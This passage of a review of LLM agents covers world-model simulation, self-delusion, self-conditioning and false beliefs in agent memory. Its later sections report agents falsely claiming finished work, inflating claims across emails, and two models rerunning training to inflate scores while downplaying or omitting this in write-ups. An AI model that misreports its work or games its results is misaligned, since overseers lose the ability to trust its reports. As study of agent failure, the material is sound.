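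A model cannot work out what is in a closed drawer by reasoning alone. In 572 of the decisions, the best action was to visit or open somewhere new. On these decisions, giving the models the true results of actions raised accuracy by 18 to 21 points, while using their own predictions changed it by between −3.0 and +2.1 points.

### Why whole games can still improve

Chen and Chen then let Qwen and Gemma play 134 complete games of up to 40 steps. At each step the agent sampled eight actions, kept up to four different ones, rated them with the help of notes and took the best. The results, in per cent of games solved, look quite different from the single decisions:

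| Method | Qwen 27B | Gemma 31B |
|---|---|---|
| Take the model's first choice, no rating | 74.6 | 77.6 |
| Rate the actions without notes | 81.3 | 70.9 |
| Purpose of each action | 86.6 | 73.9 |
| Recall what the agent last saw there | 87.3 | 72.4 |
| Model's own prediction | 90.3 | 76.9 |
| True result | 88.8 | 77.6 |

Qwen solved 12 more games with its own predictions as notes than when it rated actions without notes, and two more than when the notes gave the true results. It achieved two thirds of the gain with notes that only repeated an earlier observation or stated that the agent had not been there. Attaching the predictions to the wrong actions cut success to 76.1%, so extra text alone doesn't explain the improvement.

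The two sets of results are compatible because they test different situations. The single decisions came early, typically at the third step, from games that a planning program had played fairly efficiently. The agent had little history to search, and the best action was always on the list. In a full game, the agent has to deal with the results of its own earlier choices, and the record that it has already searched a shelf may be many steps back. Writing a note for "go to shelf 3" puts that fact next to the action just before the model rates it.

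In one game, Qwen had to find a watch and put it in a safe. Without notes, it searched shelves 1 to 12, opened two cabinets and the safe, then searched all twelve shelves again and failed. With its own predictions, it imagined watches on an armchair and a dresser. The armchair had none, but Qwen kept looking in plausible places, found a watch in a drawer and finished in 16 steps. Across all the games, when Qwen went somewhere new because it had predicted that the target was there, it was right only 32% of the time, but that was twice the 16% success rate of first visits without notes.

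The prompts contained at most the last ten steps, so when the agent returned to shelf 1, the prompt no longer included its first visit. Notes about earlier visits may therefore help partly by extending the agent's memory. If so, a simple list of places already searched might provide much of the same benefit.

Gemma's results show why simulation should not be compared only with the same planner without notes. Gemma's own predictions added 6.0 points over that planner, but rating the actions had already lowered its score by 6.7 points, so the full procedure solved one game fewer than taking Gemma's first choice. Recall added only 1.5 points for Gemma, which could be due to chance. Each condition had only one run per game, so the smaller gaps in the table, such as Qwen's four-game difference between recall and prediction, are also uncertain.

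### Access to an accurate simulator

If wrong predictions were the only problem, an accurate simulator should solve it. In *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026) gave agents an exact copy of their environment in four kinds of task, including crossing a frozen lake without falling in and moving objects with a robot arm. At each step, the agent could try an action in the copy or take it in the actual environment. The study covered nine models that can read images, from the GPT, Llama and Qwen families of 2024 and 2025.

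Use of the simulator varied widely between models. Llama 4 Maverick used it in 99.6% of tasks, GPT-5 in 21% and the smallest Qwen model in 7%. For questions about pictures, the simulator was a video generator, which was less reliable. GPT-5 never used it, and five other models used it for about 1% of questions or fewer. Qian and colleagues estimate that agents misused the predictions about 15% of the time.

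Access to the exact copy lowered average success for six of the nine models, left one unchanged and raised it slightly for GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini. Maverick, which used the copy most, fell from 35% to 27%. Some agents kept replanning without making progress. Others used the simulator to confirm a guess. This is risky when the request is vague, because a video generator can produce a plausible scene that fits the wrong guess. Qian and colleagues suggest simulating several possibilities and comparing them instead.

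Agents that called the simulator more often tended to do worse, but they may have called it more on harder tasks. Forcing every agent to simulate before acting is a better test, and it lowered average success on all four kinds of task. Part of that drop may be because the published procedure counts simulated steps towards the same limit as real ones, so an agent that checks every move gets only half as many real moves.

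Accurate foresight can still help. GPT-5's success on the frozen lake rose from 77% to 89% when it had the simulator, and newer models may be better at deciding when to use one.

**Mixing imagined and real results.** The agents in this study kept imagined and real results in one history. Suppose an agent in a box-pushing puzzle simulates a push to the right, and the simulator correctly returns a picture of the box one square further on. The real box hasn't moved, but that picture is now the latest one in the history, so the agent may plan its next push as if it had. An accurate simulator doesn't prevent this mistake, because the agent is treating a correct prediction as something that has already happened.

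Each imagined entry also stays in the context, where the model can build on it, and could end up in the agent's long-term memory. Qian and colleagues didn't measure how often their agents confused imagined entries with real ones, so it is unclear how much of the lost performance this explains. A developer can reduce the risk by labelling every entry as real or simulated and repeating the true current state after each simulation. Deleting the simulations once the agent has chosen is safer. WebDreamer and the ALFWorld agents worked this way, basing each new decision on real observations, which may be why their many wrong predictions did little harm.

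### When other people are acting too

A website changes mostly in response to the agent's clicks, but a market or a negotiation also changes when other people act. Ni, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied this in *From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds* using Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players write their orders in secret and then carry them out together. A fine-tuned language model predicted the whole next board correctly 65.1% of the time when it received everyone's orders, but only 20.8% of the time when it received one player's orders. Much of the difficulty therefore lay in guessing what the other players would do.

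Ni and colleagues then had an agent play ten rounds inside the model, counting a game as a success if the agent finished with at least as many supply centres as it started with. The agent succeeded in 82.8% of games inside the model, but the same orders succeeded in 41% to 42% when replayed in the real game. Replaying fixed orders is a harsh test because the opponents can respond while the agent can't adapt. But even when the agent could adapt, the same policy succeeded in only 65.0% of real games. Nobody had searched for plans that scored well in the model, so the model overestimated success even for ordinary play.

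In another test, the agent did search, proposing up to 32 sets of orders each round while the model predicted the board that would follow from each. As the number of candidates grew, the predicted gain from the chosen set rose but the realised gain did not, which is the selection effect described earlier for robot planners. When the other players' real orders were supplied, considering more candidates improved play, and choosing among ten candidates helped nearly as much with the best model as with the game's own rules engine.

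Comparing candidates is especially hard here because the model may predict different opponent moves for each one. Ni and colleagues changed a player's orders in ways that left the real next board the same. When the fine-tuned models weren't given the other players' orders, they still predicted a difference in more than half of these cases. The agent may therefore prefer one plan because the model happened to predict weaker replies to it. Ni and colleagues recommend considering a range of possible replies. It would also make sense to score every candidate against the same set of replies.

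The imagined games were more useful as training data. A policy trained on 1,000 real and 1,000 imagined games succeeded 53.5% of the time, compared with 54.0% for one trained on 2,000 real games and 47.5% for one trained on 1,000 real games.

### Training agents to look ahead

Training can improve both the predictions and the agent's use of them. In *Imagine-then-Plan*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a language model on expert demonstrations and the agent's own attempts so that it could predict the results of actions. Before each real action, the agent chooses how many steps to imagine, and may choose none.

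To teach it that choice, the researchers looked for the number of imagined steps that most increased the natural log probability of the expert's next action, after subtracting a penalty for each step. Suppose one imagined step raises the probability from 0.40 to 0.60 and a second raises it to 0.62. The gains in log probability are 0.41 and 0.03. If the penalty is 0.1 per step, imagining one step is best, because the second step adds less than its penalty. The agent then practised in the real environment, where its reward also included a penalty for imagining.

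With an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, this agent solved 88.6% of ALFWorld tasks, compared with 82.1% for the best rival method in the main comparison. On a tool-use benchmark, it solved 68% of tasks, against 44%. A version that didn't require training the agent itself further reached 41.4% on ALFWorld, compared with 28.6% for RAP.

Practice in the real environment was crucial. Without it, the agent solved 71.4% of ALFWorld tasks, hardly more than the 70.7% it solved by copying experts without imagining outcomes. This is possibly because the imagined sequences in the earlier training followed the expert's actions, so the agent could succeed by copying the first action. Practice also teaches an agent skills unrelated to looking ahead, and this comparison can't separate the effect of those skills from that of better looking ahead.

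When Liu and colleagues fixed the number of steps the agent imagined ahead, success peaked at three steps, and the predicted facts became less accurate with every extra step. The agent succeeded more often, with less computation, when it chose the number itself. In the version without further agent training, a much larger general-purpose model that had not been trained on ALFWorld was a worse predictor than the small fine-tuned models.

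In *Internalizing the Future*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained a single 2-billion-parameter model to write a forecast and a confidence level before each action. At first they only fine-tuned it on examples of such forecasts. It learned the format but not the skill, and its average score on seven sets of search questions was 37.4, slightly below the 38.2 of a model trained without forecasts. They call this the "format-capability gap".

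Their remedy was to put summaries of what happened next into a much larger body of earlier training data, so that the model learned to predict before it learned the format. Reinforcement learning then rewarded forecasts whose key terms turned up later in the real attempt. It also rewarded accurate confidence by the formula

reward = I − (q − I)²

Here q is the stated confidence, and I is 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A confidence of 0.8 gets a reward of 0.96 after a success and −0.64 after a failure. The average reward is highest when the stated confidence equals the true chance of success, so exaggerating lowers it. This matters because the model's stated confidence also formed part of the reward for its actions.

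The finished model averaged 50.6 on the search questions, against 48.4 for the best rival built on the standard base model. On competition mathematics the gain was smaller, from 28.6% to 29.5% of attempts correct. These gains are modest for so much training, but both Zhang and colleagues' model and the Imagine-then-Plan agent learned from real outcomes, a form of correction that an untrained model doesn't get when it is prompted to imagine.

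### Simulate, recall or check

Simulating outcomes is worthwhile because observing the result of each action doesn't reveal every danger. A cooking robot can slice raw chicken and then chop salad on the same board, and every action will succeed even though the chicken can contaminate the salad. *SIMMER* (Lu, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) tested language models on 100 kitchen tasks with hidden dangers of this kind. GPT-5.4's plans averaged 1.11 hidden failures. An agent that received feedback after each step almost never attempted an impossible action, but it averaged 1.98 hidden failures because the feedback didn't reveal them.

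When Lu and colleagues told GPT-5.4 to predict each action's effects and check them for problems before committing to it, hidden failures fell to 0.34 per plan. Tracking the state of the kitchen made no difference by itself (1.13 failures per plan), while safety checks alone cut the rate to 0.55. GPT-5.4 presumably already contained the information that raw chicken contaminates a cutting board. As with the notes in ALFWorld, the prompt probably helped mainly by getting the model to use that information at the right moment.

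An agent should simulate before taking actions that it can't undo, especially when a mistake would produce no error message. The prompt should cover what could go wrong as well as what would happen. For ordinary choices, simulation is most promising when the model predicting outcomes has information that the model choosing actions lacks, either because it is a stronger model or because it has trained on that environment.

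When the agent has already seen the answer, recall is the better choice. Copying the last observation of a shelf takes no extra call to the language model, and the copy can't contain an invented watch. The copy can be out of date, so it should include the time of the observation. If other people might have moved things since then, the agent needs to look again.

An agent should check the environment, if it can do so harmlessly, instead of predicting whether an action is possible, what a closed drawer contains or what another player will do. A web agent can open the order summary before paying, and a coding agent can list a folder's contents before deleting it. When the agent can't check in advance, as with an opponent's secret orders, it should consider several possibilities and prefer an action that works reasonably well under most of them.

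Developers can find out which of these their agent needs by repeating the placebo test in a sandbox. If true results don't improve the agent's choices, the problem is the scoring, and better predictions won't help. If true results help but the agent's own predictions don't, the agent needs a better predictor or more chances to check. If recalled observations do as well as predictions, the agent can skip the simulation. The test should cover whole tasks as well as single decisions, and include an agent that takes the model's first choice.

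## Keeping an agent's own outputs from counting as evidence

An agent can delete its self-simulations after each choice, as the ALFWorld agents did, but it still needs some record of its actions and conclusions. That record can mislead it in two ways. In self-delusion, an agent treats its own action as evidence about a fact it doesn't know. In self-conditioning, mistakes already in a model's context make new mistakes more likely, even when the model has all the information it needs.

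### Guessing a box, then believing the guess

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) explains self-delusion with two boxes. One holds a prize and the other a frog, and the prize is equally likely to be in either. A model learns from recordings of experts who knew where the prize was. The recordings show which box each expert opened and what was inside, but not what the expert knew beforehand. The experts in the original example never make a mistake, but suppose here that they choose correctly 90% of the time.

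The model works well as a predictor. Before an expert moves, it gives each box a probability of 50%. When the expert opens the left box, it calculates

P(prize left | chose left) = (0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.9.

This is correct, because the expert's choice carried information.

Now the model has to choose a box itself. It has no information about where the prize is, so it picks at random and gets the left-hand box. If it applies the same formula to its own choice, it assigns a 90% probability to the prize being in that box, as it would have done for the right-hand box if it had picked that one.

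The correct calculation treats the choice as an intervention, which means setting a quantity from outside instead of observing the value it takes by itself. Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Machine Learning*, use the example of a farmer's sprinkler. If the time it runs normally depends on the season, seeing it run for ten minutes is evidence about the season. A farmer who sets it to ten minutes learns nothing about the season from doing so. The usual notation for an intervention is "do". The model picks left with probability 0.5 wherever the prize is, so

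P(prize left | do(chose left)) = (0.5 × 0.5) / (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 0.5.

The agent can still learn from what happens after it makes a choice, such as finding a frog, but not from having made the choice. The exception is a fact that the action brings about. A robot that puts the prize in the left box has good reason to believe the prize is there. A successful command to create a file is evidence that the file exists, but deciding to open a file is not.

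### How a belief can survive failure

Looking in the box reveals what it contains immediately, but in a noisier task self-delusion can persist despite contrary evidence. Ortega and colleagues give the example of five slot machines. The best one pays out 75% of the time and each of the others 25%. An expert who knows which is best plays it 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. The model has to imitate the expert without knowing which machine is best.

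Suppose it plays machine 3. If it counts that choice as evidence, the odds that machine 3, rather than any given other machine, is the best rise sixfold (0.6/0.1). A payout then triples the odds (0.75/0.25), and no payout divides them by 3. The table shows the combined effect.

| Result of playing machine 3 | Choice counted as evidence | Choice treated as an intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Payout | odds × 18 | odds × 3 |
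| No payout | odds × 2 | odds ÷ 3 |

A model that counts its choices as evidence therefore becomes more confident in a machine each time it plays that machine, even when it loses. Ortega and colleagues compare this method with treating choices as interventions, showing three runs of 20 rounds for each. The model that counted its choices as evidence settled on the best machine in only one run, and in another it played the same bad machine 19 times for five payouts. With choices treated as interventions, the model was playing the best machine almost every time by the end of all three runs.

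*Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) describes how the same thing could happen in text. A language model that can't identify the author of a research paper guesses "Maxwell". In its training data, people who named an author usually knew who it was, so the model may treat the name as a fact and build on it in the next sentence.

### When self-delusion disappears

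Self-delusion arises only when the demonstrators acted on a fact hidden from the agent. If they had seen only what the agent sees, their choices would have carried no extra information, and both formulas would give the same answer. The problem is small when the agent's observations soon reveal the hidden fact.

A larger model or more recordings of the same kind won't help. In the recordings, the opened box contains the prize 90% of the time, and a better model learns this more exactly.

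The remedy is to train on data in which the agent made the choices. Ortega and colleagues propose counterfactual teaching, in which the agent predicts what the expert would do, draws its own action from that prediction and carries it out. The expert then reveals the action they would have taken, and training penalises the agent if it gave that action a low probability. Because the agent chose without knowing the hidden fact, its past choices don't help it predict the expert's, and it learns to disregard them.

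This requires an expert who knows the hidden fact and is available throughout training, because recordings alone are not enough. If the recorded expert played machine 2 and the agent plays machine 4, the rest of the recording no longer applies. Another recording that starts with machine 4 may come from a game with a different best machine. Ortega and colleagues left open the problem of learning from recordings alone.

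Douglas and colleagues tested fine-tuning the model on its own behaviour, a remedy that needs no expert. In their Padlock game, the player flips one of 15 switches per turn, and the lock opens when all of them match a secret code. The first ten digits of the code are always the same, but the last five change from game to game. A small model was trained on recordings of experts who knew the whole code, so it learned that the lock opens once an expert has finished flipping switches. When the model played by itself, it had to guess the last five digits, but it still predicted success.

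Douglas and colleagues then had the model play, labelled its failures as failures and trained it on the results. Their measure of delusion, the gap between the predicted and true chances that the lock had opened, fell from 1.39 to 0.18. The share of locks the model opened hardly changed, going from 16.3% to 17.1%, because the training couldn't reveal a code that changes every game. But the model had learned that it might have failed, which is still useful because an agent that expects success has no reason to check or try again.

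An agent's own move can also mislead it about its future skill. In another of Douglas and colleagues' examples, a player chooses a diamond or a heart three times. Three diamonds always win, starting with a heart wins half the time, and anything else loses. If players choose at random, only a quarter of those who start with a diamond win. A model that learned from these players and imitates the winners will start with a heart two times out of three. Yet it would always win if it started with a diamond, because it would then keep choosing diamonds, as those winners did. Training on its own successful games corrects this too. In noughts and crosses, two rounds of such training raised a model's average score from 0.71 to 0.83 out of 1 in games where it moved first.

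### Errors that lead to more errors

Self-conditioning occurs even when no fact is hidden from the model. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave language models a dictionary of 100 five-letter words, each with a number from −99 to 99. Each turn names one word, and the model adds its number to a running total. If "alarm" is 88 and "coach" is −31, the total after both is 57. All but the smallest models got the first step right almost every time, but within 15 turns even the best model in the main test, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs.

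Long tasks are hard even if accuracy stays constant. If each step succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then H steps in a row succeed with probability p^H. Setting this equal to the required success rate s gives

H = ln(s) / ln(p).

An agent with 99% accuracy per step can take about 69 steps before its chance of success falls to 50%, and one with 99.9% accuracy can take about 693. To keep a 90% chance of success, they can take only about 10 and 105 steps, respectively.

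In the running-sum task, accuracy fell as the runs went on, even though Sinha and colleagues counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, whether or not that total was right. The cause could have been the growing length of the context or the errors in it. To separate the two, they replaced the model's earlier answers with a history in which they controlled the share of wrong ones, then measured accuracy at turn 100. Accuracy was lower than at the start even when the history had no errors, so length had an effect of its own. It fell further as the share of wrong answers rose, which shows self-conditioning.

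Larger models handled long histories better. Three models with over 200 billion parameters were almost perfect at turn 100 after an error-free history, but they still did worse when the history contained more errors. Sinha and colleagues suggest that self-conditioning comes from the same ability that lets a model learn from examples in its prompt. A model trained to produce likely continuations may follow a record full of mistakes with another mistake, and larger models are better at finding the likely continuation.

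Self-conditioning matters in tasks where an agent could recover from a mistake and continue. It doesn't shorten the horizon H, which ends at the first error, because until then the context contains no errors to imitate. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) gives a rough formula for the effect. If each expected earlier error adds c to the chance of a new one, an initial error rate q grows to q(1 + c)^(t − 1) at step t. With q = 0.01 and c = 0.02, the error rate reaches about 7% by step 100, and the expected number of errors over those steps is 3.1, compared with 1 if c were 0. The paper doesn't fit the formula to data, so it shows only how a small effect could build up.

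### Why thinking helps, and where it doesn't

Reinforcement learning trains some models to write out their reasoning before they answer. Sinha and colleagues found that Qwen3 models of this kind resisted self-conditioning, with stable accuracy at turn 100 even when every earlier answer was wrong. This may be because the training rewards correct answers instead of likely continuations. It may also be because the system deleted the reasoning from earlier turns, and the models' new reasoning didn't refer back to their old answers. Telling an ordinary model to think step by step did not prevent self-conditioning.

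Thinking gives less protection when the earlier mistake is a wrong attempt at the same problem. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave reasoning models a hard problem with a wrong solution and told them to check the solution first. On ten problems from a 2024 mathematics competition, this cut GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy from 52% to 18%. GPT-5's accuracy barely changed on those problems, but fell from 87.5% to 81.7% on 13 problems from the next year. Labelling the solution as wrong did not restore the accuracy of the models tested that way. In an arithmetic puzzle, their new answers were still structurally closer to the wrong one than answers written from scratch were.

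The wrong solutions came from other models, so this isn't quite self-conditioning. But GPT-OSS-20B became less accurate when it repeatedly revised its own answers, while majority votes among its independent attempts became more accurate. Mistakes can also persist within a single chain of reasoning. *Thinking Traps in Long Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reports that an early wrong commitment dominated the later reasoning in 89% of the reasoning errors it examined across four models.

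### Choosing what stays in the context

If errors in the context cause new errors, removing them should help. Sinha and colleagues limited Gemma 3 12B's context to its most recent turns. The fewer turns the context contained, the longer the model stayed accurate. A short window suits the running-sum task because the next total depends only on the last total and the new word. It wouldn't work for an agent that needs an instruction from 40 turns ago, and it can still pass on a wrong total.

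Prompting models to check their previous total worked less well. It helped Gemma 3 models at first, but the checks filled the context sooner, and accuracy then fell more sharply. Qwen3 thinking models barely improved, partly because they made arithmetic mistakes while checking.

Cleaning up a wrong solution can recover much of the lost accuracy. Cheng and colleagues had models write a fresh strategy, then keep only the steps of the old solution that seemed correct and useful. On hard science questions, this raised GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy from 17% to 44%, although it scored 47% with no old solution. On one set of mathematics problems, Nemotron-32B scored 92% with the cleaned solution and 80% with none. Cheng and colleagues also trained GPT-OSS-20B to start again after finding an error, which helped but made it worse at using correct solutions.

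In ordinary conversations, models often need little of what they wrote earlier. In *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) replaced each earlier reply in real chat logs with a one-sentence summary. The new responses were often as good as those written with the full history, and sometimes better. Deleting the whole history, including the user's messages, made them much worse.

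An agent also has to keep track of its current state, and adding text to help it can introduce errors. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026), a Qwen3 model with 8 billion parameters and thinking turned off processed 400 records per run and numbered each reply. It made no numbering errors in 20 runs. When irrelevant text came before each record, the numbering went wrong in all 20. A list of the record codes already seen helped the model recognise repeats but also broke the numbering in every run.

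Serval then changed one number in the model's history to ten more than the correct value. In all 20 runs, the model continued counting from the wrong number, correctly adding one at each later step. It had therefore inherited a false state, which isn't self-conditioning in Sinha and colleagues' sense. When a reminder of the true count came before every later message, all 20 runs returned to the correct number within two steps.

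A final test tried several remedies over 200 steps, with irrelevant text added before every record. The runs without this text came from the earlier experiment.

| Added before the records | Runs with a counting error, out of 20 | Replies with a wrong count |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0% |
| Irrelevant text | 15 | 37% |
| Irrelevant text and neutral filler | 19 | 43% |
| Irrelevant text and the true count, every time | 0 | 0% |
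| Irrelevant text and the true count, once after the first error | 15 | 21% |

The filler was as long as the reminder, so length alone can't explain why the reminder worked. A single reminder was unreliable, and in five of the 15 runs where the count had gone wrong, the count never recovered. The true count came from a program outside the model. Developers can easily supply a true value for a step number or an account balance, but not for a judgement such as whether a customer has agreed to a change.

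### Evidence from real agents

The evidence for self-delusion comes mainly from mathematics and toy experiments. If a hidden fact guided the demonstrators and the agent counts its own choices as evidence about that fact, it will delude itself. Nobody knows how often this happens in deployed language-model agents. Developers already train assistants on their own outputs. Douglas and colleagues expect this to reduce the problem, but they didn't test full-scale language models.

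A test in *Written Once, Read Differently* (Armstrong, 2026) comes closer. Armstrong put a "yes" or "no" into 22 models' histories as their own answer to a question such as whether chess is a sport, then asked a related question. The imposed answer shifted the next one, and suppressing a single shared pattern of internal activity removed at least 83% of the effect in every model. This doesn't establish self-delusion, because the models were mainly playing survey respondents, and a real respondent's first answer helps predict the second.

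The evidence for self-conditioning is stronger, because editing the history showed directly that errors cause more errors. But these experiments used simple, artificial tasks. Sinha and colleagues also read descriptions of failed runs on three agent benchmarks and judged that similar behaviour appeared in about 20% of failures on GAIA (general assistant tasks), 33% on WebShop (online shopping) and 48% on ALFWorld. They looked for agents that repeated their mistakes, but an agent might also do this because it lacks a better idea, and they didn't edit these histories to tell the two causes apart.

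In real chat logs, Huang and colleagues found that errors or unwanted habits from earlier replies affected 14.3% of GPT-5.2's responses. In one conversation, a setting for one data-analysis method carried over into code for another and caused a bug. When the researchers replaced the earlier replies with unrelated text, the problem disappeared in all 96 cases they retested. This result was partly guaranteed, since a mistake can't carry over from a reply that has been removed. Another language model also did the labelling, and chats may not represent agents that use tools.

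Developers can test their agents for both problems. To test for self-delusion, they can choose an action for the agent at random and, before it sees the result, ask it how likely the hidden fact is. The answer shouldn't depend on which action they chose, unless that action could have changed the fact. To test for self-conditioning, they can take a log with mistakes, correct them in a copy, and have the agent continue many times from each version. If it makes fewer new mistakes after the corrected log, trimming or repairing the context should help. Neither will remove a false belief that the agent has saved to its long-term memory.

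## Finding and correcting false beliefs in an agent's memory

An agent that works for days produces more text than fits in its context, so it keeps shorter notes that summarize what has happened, list its goals, and record lessons from failed attempts. These notes tend to leave out the reasons for the conclusions they record. For example, "There may be a contact list, but I haven't found it" can turn into "locate the contact list", and the agent then writes its next summary from the shorter version.

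The AI Village is a long-running project in which language-model agents, each with its own computer, pursue shared goals. Each agent updates a memory file after 40 actions. When the file gets too long, the agent condenses it and continues from the shorter version. Kozobarich reports in *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* that agents often catch a false memory within a session, because they can still check their action logs. But after enough summaries, only a conclusion remains, such as "I checked the document thoroughly".

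Doubts disappear easily because once a summary drops one, later summaries can't restore it. If each summary has a 10% chance of leaving out the words "not confirmed", the chance that they are gone after ten summaries is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%.

### Why failure doesn't correct the belief

A false entry can stay in an agent's memory through many failures. The agent reads the entry in its next session, acts on it and fails, but it explains the failure in a way that assumes the entry is true, and then saves the explanation too. Tekofsky's *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?* describes how Gemini 2.5 Pro spent most of two weeks failing to list a product in its online shop because it kept clicking in the wrong place. It recorded these failures in its memory as interface errors, which led it to expect that the next misclick would be a bug as well.

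Some persistence is reasonable. Suppose an agent is 90% sure that an item exists, and that if it does, it is equally likely to be in any of 20 places. After searching five places and finding nothing, the agent should still be 87% sure, since (0.9 × 0.75) / (0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1) = 0.87. After 15 it should be 69% sure, and after all 20 it should give up. But this works only if the agent remembers its failed searches. If each summary keeps "find the item" and drops the list of places already searched, the agent starts every session at 90% again and may never stop.

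### An item from the wrong version of the game

The independent developer Joel Zhang built a system that let Gemini 2.5 Pro play Pokémon Blue. At one point in the game, a thirsty guard blocks the way until the player gives him a drink from a vending machine. In later remakes, he wants an item called TEA, which doesn't exist in the original. According to Google's technical report, *Gemini 2.5* (2025), the agent became convinced several times that it needed the TEA, and spent many hours looking for it or trying to give it to the guard.

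The system summarised the agent's actions every 100 turns and compressed the summaries every 1,000. It also kept several lists of goals, so one false belief could be stored in many places. The report calls this "context poisoning" and notes that it can take a very long time to undo. Correcting one copy may not help, because the agent can restore the belief from another.

Every 25 turns, a second instance of Gemini reviewed the agent's play and tried to point out hallucinations. But this reviewer read the same context as the agent and, according to *Gemini 2.5*, caused some of the fixations itself. The system's map was better protected because a program added each part only after the player had explored it, which kept the agent from adding imagined places.

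The TEA belief came from the model's training, so clearing the notes would not have removed its source. For a second playthrough, the prompt included an instruction to act as a complete newcomer and disregard prior knowledge of the game. The agent then avoided several hallucinations from other Pokémon games, although the instruction may also have kept it from using correct knowledge.

### The contact list that never existed

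In 2025, four Village agents were organising a public reading of a story they had written. AI Digest's *Season 2 Recap* describes how OpenAI's o3 invented a 93-person mailing list and told Claude Sonnet 3.7 to look it up. Sonnet thought it was being told to create a file, and made an empty one with "93" in its name. All four agents then spent four days trying to recover the contacts, although several people told them that the list had never existed. Claude Opus 4 eventually tried to rebuild the list from its mailbox, and produced one made up of the agents themselves and the project's help desk. Tekofsky estimates that each agent lost more than eight hours.

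The project's timeline, AI Digest's *Write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person*, quotes an organiser who told the agents that they had not lost any sign-ups, and that one of them had probably hallucinated the responses and "then you all recorded it to your memory". The rest of the timeline is less reliable, because an AI model wrote it. According to that part, o3 reported SHA-256 hashes for the missing files, but a hash is calculated from a file's contents, so a file that doesn't exist can't have one. The timeline also records that two days before the event, Opus opened the actual sign-up form and found eight real replies.

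o3 seems to have been unusually prone to this. AI Village's *What Do We Tell the Humans?* describes its habit of filling gaps with plausible placeholders, such as a made-up account name, and later treating them as real. The article's explanation is that o3 forgot they were made up as it compressed its memory. The project eventually removed o3 after months of invented information. Models from late 2025 did better, although the Village runs only one copy of each model, so it can't separate a model's tendencies from the effects of one particular memory file.

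A person's correction doesn't always work either. Kozobarich describes agents that spent a day looking for a document they had hallucinated. When people told them that it didn't exist, the agents took this as an attempt to make them doubt their memory. They treated the records of their search as evidence that the document was real. One of the agents later wrote a history of the Village that made the correction part of the false account, presenting the episode as a moment when the agents trusted their shared experience over official statements.

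### Reports of work that never happened

Village agents also reported finishing tasks they had not done. Claude Sonnet 3.7 reported that it had sent promotional emails and set up landing pages for its shop, until a fan wrote to say that none of this had happened. Claude Opus 4.1 claimed to be winning at mahjong without having matched a single piece. Once an agent saves such a claim as a completed step, it has little reason to recheck the task.

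Newer agents still do this. In *Frontier coding agents claim work they didn't do*, NolanSmyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked 12 agents to review collections of code or documents, then compared their final reports with the transcripts. In two thirds of the runs, the agent left some files unopened. In about four fifths of those, it didn't tell the user, and it often claimed to have read everything. Agents missed planted defects almost twice as often in runs with such false reports as in runs where they opened every file. Much of that gap presumably comes from the unread files, but a false report also removes the user's reason to check them.

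A false claim can grow as agents repeat it. Several Village agents promoted a tool that checks whether people qualify for benefits, and the charity Heifer International turned it down. Claude Sonnet 4.5 told the others that Heifer had declined the tool but also "validated" it, and called this "social proof". Opus 4.1's memory file then contained both the rejection and the social proof. Over dozens of emails, Opus 4.1 inflated the claim until it was saying that Heifer was deploying the tool around the world.

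It is hard to say whether this was lying. An agent that holds a false belief will usually act on it even when doing so works against its own interests, as the agents did when they searched for the contact list. To show that an agent lied, developers need evidence that it knew its claim was false. AI Village at first reported finding no such evidence in the agents' reasoning. A later review of 109,000 reasoning summaries, which Tekofsky describes, found 64 cases (about one in 1,700) in which an agent expressed an intention to fabricate something and then did so. The review may have missed other cases, because agents can deceive without writing down that they intend to.

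*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a case that looks more like deception than false belief. The authors' research group, Epoch AI, gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each 3,000 GPU-hours to invent a training method. When the models struggled, both reran almost identical training runs so that random variation would make a useless method look better. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up. Sol left them out of its own. The transcripts show that both models recognised that the reruns would inflate their scores, although Owen and Bye say it is unclear how much was intentional cheating and how much was confusion.

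Better memory would not have prevented those write-ups, because the models already had the relevant information. But an agent that continued the project after reading only the write-up would start with a false belief and have no way of knowing it was false.

### Measuring lessons that stop changing

In *Honest Lying*, Dixit, Kamal and Oates (2026) studied Reflexion, a method in which the agent writes a short reflection on what went wrong after each failed attempt and reads it before trying again. They use "memory confabulation" for cases in which the agent saves a false account and keeps acting on it despite contrary evidence. They examined existing logs from 134 tasks in ALFWorld, the household text game described earlier, with up to 15 attempts at each. The model was gpt-3.5-turbo, which is several generations old.

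Their Reflection Repetition Rate (RRR) measures how often an agent repeats itself:

RRR = (reflections after the first that nearly copy an earlier one) / (total reflections − 1)

Two reflections count as near-copies if a text-matching program scores their similarity at 0.85 or higher out of 1. If an agent writes five reflections, and the third and fifth nearly copy the first, the rate is two out of the four later reflections, or 0.5. Dixit and colleagues call an environment (their word for a single task setting) frozen if its rate is 0.5 or higher.

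Of the 50 environments where the agent wrote any reflections, 16 were frozen. These took an average of 7.6 trials, compared with 1.5 for the other 34, and the rank correlation between RRR and the number of trials was 0.81. Part of that correlation comes from how RRR is defined, because an agent that writes only one reflection can't repeat itself, and each later reflection has more earlier ones to match.

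None of the 121 reflections in the frozen environments named the right object. In one environment, the task was to cool a mug and put it in a coffee machine. All 14 reflections there were about a tomato and a microwave, even though the game displayed the correct task before every attempt.

Another, simpler explanation for a score of exactly zero could be a mismatch between the game files and the logs, which would make every reflection look wrong. The researchers took the correct object from the name of each game file, and they don't report checking it against the task text in the logs.

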